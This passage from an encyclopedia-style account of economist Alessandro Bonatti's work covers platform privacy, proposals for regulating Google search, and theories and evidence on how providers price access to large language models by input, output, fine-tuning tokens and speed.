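The result on consent may not hold for data that also reveals something about other people. In the social data model, the intermediary asks everyone for permission, and people still agree to deals that leave them worse off as a group. Bonatti reviews both this problem and the platform model in *The Platform Dimension of Digital Privacy* (2023). He concludes that protecting privacy and competition at the same time is hard, because platforms use data both to improve matches and to strengthen advertisers' market power.

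### Regulating search engines

Bonatti has also taken a position on policy, in an article with ten coauthors on Google's dominance of internet search. Omidyar Network, a funder of the project, announced its first release in May 2021. *More Competitive Search Through Regulation* (Heidhues, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023) argues that search engines with more users learn to give better results, which attracts still more users. Google adds to this advantage by paying to be the default search engine on other companies' devices. The article cites estimates that Google's payments to Apple grew from about $1 billion a year to more than $15 billion.

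The authors propose a list of measures from which regulators could choose:

- Ban dominant search engines from buying exclusive default positions.
- Ban contracts that make phone manufacturers preinstall a bundle of Google apps or keep them from building competing versions of Android, or else separate Android from Google.
- Require Google to license its index of the web and its data on searches and clicks to rivals on fair terms.
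- Reserve at least half of the first results screen for unpaid results, and forbid Google to favor its own services there.
- Review mergers more strictly, stop exclusive defaults from spreading to voice assistants, and maintain ongoing oversight of data security and fraud.

Not every author would adopt every measure, according to the article, so the list does not show which ones Bonatti would choose. As a group, they think most of the measures will be necessary and consider the European Commission's earlier remedies against Google largely ineffective. The proposal on unpaid results fits the platform model, in which free links lower prices. Licensing search data would help new competitors, but it would also give more companies access to records of people's searches.

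Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation funded the article, and Omidyar employed one of its authors when the article first came out. Omidyar also supported the research on digital platforms.

In February 2025, Fiona Scott Morton, a co-author, sent the article to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which was investigating whether Google had "strategic market status" in search. In a more cautious submission to the same investigation for the International Center for Law & Economics, Albrecht, Auer and colleagues asked the authority to consider several recent market developments before giving Google that status.

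## Pricing large language models, 2025 to 2026

Selling access to a language model is also a way of selling information. In February 2025, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin asked how a monopolist should price this access in *The Economics of Large Language Models*. In their 2018 theory of selling information, the seller decides what to reveal, whereas in the 2025 paper the buyer pays for computing that makes her own decisions more precise, and only she knows how much that precision is worth to her.

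### Three kinds of tokens

Providers usually meter use in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The theory has three kinds. Input tokens are the buyer's question and any documents she attaches. Output tokens are the answer, including any reasoning the model writes first. Fine-tuning tokens are data, such as a set of labeled X-ray scans, used to train an existing model further for a particular purpose. A buyer uses input and output tokens separately for each task, while fine-tuning improves her results on every task.

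If a task gets x input tokens and y output tokens, and the buyer has fine-tuned with z tokens, then

precision = x^α · y^β · (b + z)^γ.

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. The number b is the language model's quality before fine-tuning. The exponents are positive and add up to less than 1, so returns diminish. In the paper's main example, each exponent is 1/4 and b is 1. Doubling the input tokens then raises precision by about 19%, and doubling both input and output tokens raises it by 41%. Because the function multiplies the three terms, output tokens are worthless without some input tokens, and fine-tuning makes both input and output tokens more valuable.

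### One number for each buyer

Buyers differ in how much they value each task. One may need passable answers to thousands of routine questions, while another may need excellent answers to a few hard ones. The seller doesn't know these values, and screening problems with many unknown values per buyer are usually intractable.

Bergemann and his coauthors get around this by assuming that the same production function applies to every task. If the buyer is free to divide her tokens among tasks, her entire list of values w_i then collapses into a single index:

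θ = (∫ w_i^(1/(1−α−β)) di)^(1−α−β).

With exponents of 1/4, θ is the square root of the average squared value. A buyer who values every task at 0.5 therefore has a θ of 0.5, as does a buyer who values a quarter of her tasks at 1 and the rest at zero. If each gets 0.25 units of input and 0.25 units of output, the first buyer spreads them evenly and gets a value of 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25. The second uses everything on the quarter of tasks she values, which gives each of those tasks one unit of input and one of output, and she also gets a value of 0.25. Any other package would also be worth the same to both buyers, so the seller doesn't need to tell them apart.

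### A menu of two-part tariffs

This takes the seller back to the Mussa-Rosen model, with θ in place of the buyer's value. The best menu can take the form of two-part tariffs, each a fixed fee plus a price per unit. The price of each kind of token is

price = cost × θ / virtual value of θ.

In the example, each buyer values some share of her tasks equally and places no value on the rest. Both the share and the value per task are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Low values of θ are therefore more common than high ones, and the virtual value is (3θ − 1)/2. Each token costs the seller 0.125.

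A buyer with a θ of 0.5 has a virtual value of 0.25, so the seller charges her twice its cost, or 0.25 per unit. At that price she buys 0.25 units each of input and output tokens. She does no fine-tuning, because the first bit would be worth only 0.0625 per unit to her. She pays 0.125 for tokens and a fixed fee of 0.083, for a total of 0.208. If the seller charged only its costs, she would use four times as many tokens.

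| | Buyer with θ = 0.5 | Buyer with θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 0.25 | 8.35 |
| Output tokens | 0.25 | 8.35 |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0 | 7.35 |
| Price per unit | 0.25 | 0.132 |
| Fixed fee | 0.083 | 0.458 |
| Total payment | 0.208 | 3.64 |
| Seller's cost | 0.063 | 3.01 |

The fee deters light users from buying the cheaper tokens. Paying 0.132 per unit instead of 0.25 would be worth about 0.11 to the first buyer, but she would have to pay 0.375 more up front. The seller also applies the same markup to all three kinds of token, so that buyers have no reason to replace one kind with another that costs more to supply.

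In the paper's abstract, "higher markups for more intensive users" refers to the seller's total margin, not the markup on each token. As θ rises from the first buyer to the second, the markup per token falls from 100% to 6%, but the fixed fee rises, and the total margin rises with it, from about 0.15 to 0.64.

In this example the seller turns away the 56% of buyers with a θ below 1/3. A third of all buyers purchase tokens without fine-tuning, and the remaining 11% fine-tune.

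### When the seller controls how tokens are used

The index works because buyers can move tokens freely between tasks. Some contracts restrict this, for example by limiting the number of users or by charging different rates for coding and creative writing. In the example, the seller's profit per potential buyer is 0.101 if it can specify the tokens for each task and 0.090, or 11% less, if it can specify only the totals.

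Control helps because the seller no longer has to treat buyers with the same θ alike. It can offer plans that cap the number of tasks, and in the example it costs the seller nothing to get buyers to reveal how many tasks they have. A buyer who claimed too few would get a smaller plan with less surplus, and one who claimed too many would pay for tasks she doesn't have. The seller then screens only for the value per task. It no longer serves the buyer who values each of her tasks at 0.5, since her virtual value is now zero. The buyer who values a quarter of her tasks at 1 gets one unit each of input and output, four times as much as before.

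The gain can be larger when buyers want different things. If one buyer cares only about code and another only about contracts, neither has any use for a plan tied to the other's tasks, so the seller can charge each buyer the full value of their own plan. The seller can't do this with freely usable tokens, because a buyer could use tokens sold for contracts to write code.

### Token budgets and committed spending

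The three economists presented the paper at a computer science conference in July 2025 and later retitled it. The March 2026 revision, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, replaces two-part tariffs with committed-spend contracts, in which the buyer pays for a budget up front, then decides how to spend it at prices equal to the seller's marginal cost.

In the 2025 example, the buyer with a θ of 0.5 therefore pays 0.208 for a budget that covers tokens costing 0.063, and the buyer with a θ of 0.9 pays 3.64 for a budget of 3.01. Both get the same tokens and pay the same total as under the two-part tariff, but the seller now limits use through the size of the budget rather than the price of each token.

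*Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services* (2025) points out that any two-part tariff becomes a committed-spend contract if the seller includes the up-front fee in a minimum payment. The buyer may then get no computing for the minimum payment alone, whereas in most real cloud contracts every dollar spent buys some computing.

The revision also covers sellers with several different models, and competition between a proprietary leader and open-source rivals. According to its abstract, each element of the theory has "a direct counterpart" in the prices of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. Smolin explained the match in a March 2026 interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, *How should AI be priced?* He described three kinds of plan that can be optimal: a wallet of credits that runs out, a minimum monthly spend in exchange for lower token prices, and a subscription with a charge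 per token on top. He also expects low-value users to move to cheap open-source models, and advises a proprietary seller to respond by cutting prices for medium-value users, who are most tempted to leave.

Bonatti did not take part in that interview. A limited search found no public statement by him on AI alignment or catastrophic risk, and one cannot infer his views from a theory of pricing.

### Do real prices fit the theory?

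Smolin interprets tiered subscriptions, such as Anthropic's range from $20 to $200 a month, as the menus of a seller seeking profit. Developers who connect their own software to a language model instead pay a flat rate per token. He takes this as a sign that providers want growth, because pricing at cost maximizes the total value created. The theory fits both patterns, so the shape of a price list can't refute it without separate evidence of the seller's goal.

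Current developer prices do have the flat form. The rates below come from OpenAI's price list and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Language model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

The price of output is five times the price of input in all four cases. A uniform markup would produce a constant price ratio if the ratio of output to input costs were also constant, but the companies don't publish their costs. Large customers also negotiate private deals, which Bergemann and his coauthors expect to include discounts for scale.

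A company that charges a flat rate may still be maximizing profit rather than giving it up for growth. In the 2025 example, when the seller controls token use and the buyer doesn't fine-tune, a profit-maximizing seller charges a buyer with twice as many tasks twice as much. Buyers with different values per task would still pay different rates, so the example explains the lack of volume discounts better than it explains a single price for everyone. Competition can also push prices toward cost, whatever the seller wants.

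OpenAI's prices for fine-tuning fit the theory less well. In January 2025, OpenAI charged more per input and output token for a fine-tuned model than for the standard one, and the paper cites this as support. But in the paper's example, buyers who fine-tune pay the lowest price per token, between 0.125 and 0.167. Higher costs can't explain OpenAI's higher price within the theory, because the authors assume that fine-tuning doesn't change the cost of running a model.

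GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, comes closest to a menu of budgets. In August 2026, according to ChangeRadar's price-tracking page *GitHub Copilot*, a $39 monthly plan included $70 of credits and a $100 plan included $200. Heavier users paid less per credit, as the theory predicts. Other changes that summer had little to do with screening. New sign-ups for the individual plans were on hold, and GitHub (2026) announced at the end of August that it would reopen sign-ups for businesses. In the 2025 theory, costs are constant and capacity is unlimited, so a seller has no reason to turn away paying customers. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* reports that the credits in the Business plan fell from $30 to $19 per user because a promotion had ended, while the subscription price stayed the same.

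### Evidence on demand

Estimates of how buyers respond to prices could help to show whether sellers are pricing for profit or for growth. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied developers' use of language models through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. They estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. If a monopolist with a single flat price faced an elasticity of 1.1, it would maximize current profit by charging eleven times its cost. A lower price would suggest that it had another goal, such as growth.

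But the estimate relies on daily price differences between companies that host the same language model, and customers may respond more strongly over several months. Anthropic (2025) found an even weaker relationship between cost and use in its own data, where tasks that cost 1% more to run had 0.29% less use on average. Because this compares different tasks, it doesn't measure the effect of changing a price. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall but finds that some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total token consumption rose.

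The same research casts doubt on the assumption that one production function fits every task. Demirer and his coauthors found that no language model leads in all uses. Programmers choose models close to the frontier, while people who need translations use much weaker ones. The average price paid per million input tokens is $0.17 for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimization. Two buyers with the same θ could therefore want different products. Bergemann and his coauthors named differences between tasks as a possible extension in 2025, and the revision addresses part of the problem by including several models.

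Open-source competition looks roughly as Smolin describes it. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December. Users who value AI highly may be staying with the premium models, as in the theory. They may also care about qualities that the tests miss. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, although it cost more than twice as much per input token and scored lower on a coding test.

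### Paying for speed

A token can be worth more if it arrives sooner. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that companies hosting the same open model differed widely in speed, even where their listed prices were similar. According to OpenAI's page on *GPT-6 Astra*, slower processing costs half the standard rate and the fast mode costs double. OpenAI's price per token varies with the speed a customer chooses, but not with the volume they buy.

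McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, criticize the 2025 theory for leaving out delivery time. In their model, the value of an answer also depends on how long before the buyer's deadline it arrives. A seller with fast and slow hardware can let impatient buyers sort themselves into the fast tier, then use Mussa-Rosen screening within each tier. This sorting worked in 83% of the 105 configurations they tested with measurements from two generations of Nvidia chips. Two tiers earned 26% to 66% more than the best single tier when hardware costs were a large share of a request's value. One tier was enough when requests were very valuable and the faster chips cost only a little more.

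### Who decides how many tokens to use

In Bonatti's theory, the buyer chooses the number of tokens and both sides can count them, but in practice she chooses a prompt and learns the length of the answer afterwards. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that even the politeness of a prompt affects the length of the output, and so the bill. Buyers have some control over the number of tokens, for example through GPT-6 Astra's five levels of reasoning effort, but they can't fix it in advance.

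The seller may also know more than the buyer about what the buyer received. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a provider can bill for more tokens without changing the answer. If a language model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider can report four and double the charge for the word. Requiring providers to disclose the probabilities behind each token makes cheating harder, but the researchers built a method that still overcharges while reporting plausible tokens, and it earns more than it costs to run. They prove that per-token pricing removes the incentive to misreport only if each token's price is proportional to its number of characters. A buyer can count the characters in an answer, but not those in reasoning that the provider keeps hidden.

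Hidden reasoning creates a problem even when the provider counts the tokens honestly, because the provider often decides how much reasoning to do. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) compare charging for each hidden token with charging a fixed price per request. They tested five language model setups on 106 programming tasks. In the three setups for which they had price lists, metered bills always rose faster than computing costs as the provider generated more attempts at an answer. Metering can therefore reward a provider for doing too much reasoning, while a fixed price can lead it to do too little.

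Which rule is better depends on what a correct answer is worth. Suppose additional reasoning costs $0.10 per request and raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points, with no change in wrong answers or waiting time. The extra reasoning is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than 0.10/0.05 = $2. If metering leads to the extra reasoning and a fixed price does not, metering is better above $2 and the fixed price is better below it. The result also depends on how the model's seller pays the cloud provider that runs it. A provider that bears the computing costs and receives a flat fee prefers less reasoning under either rule.
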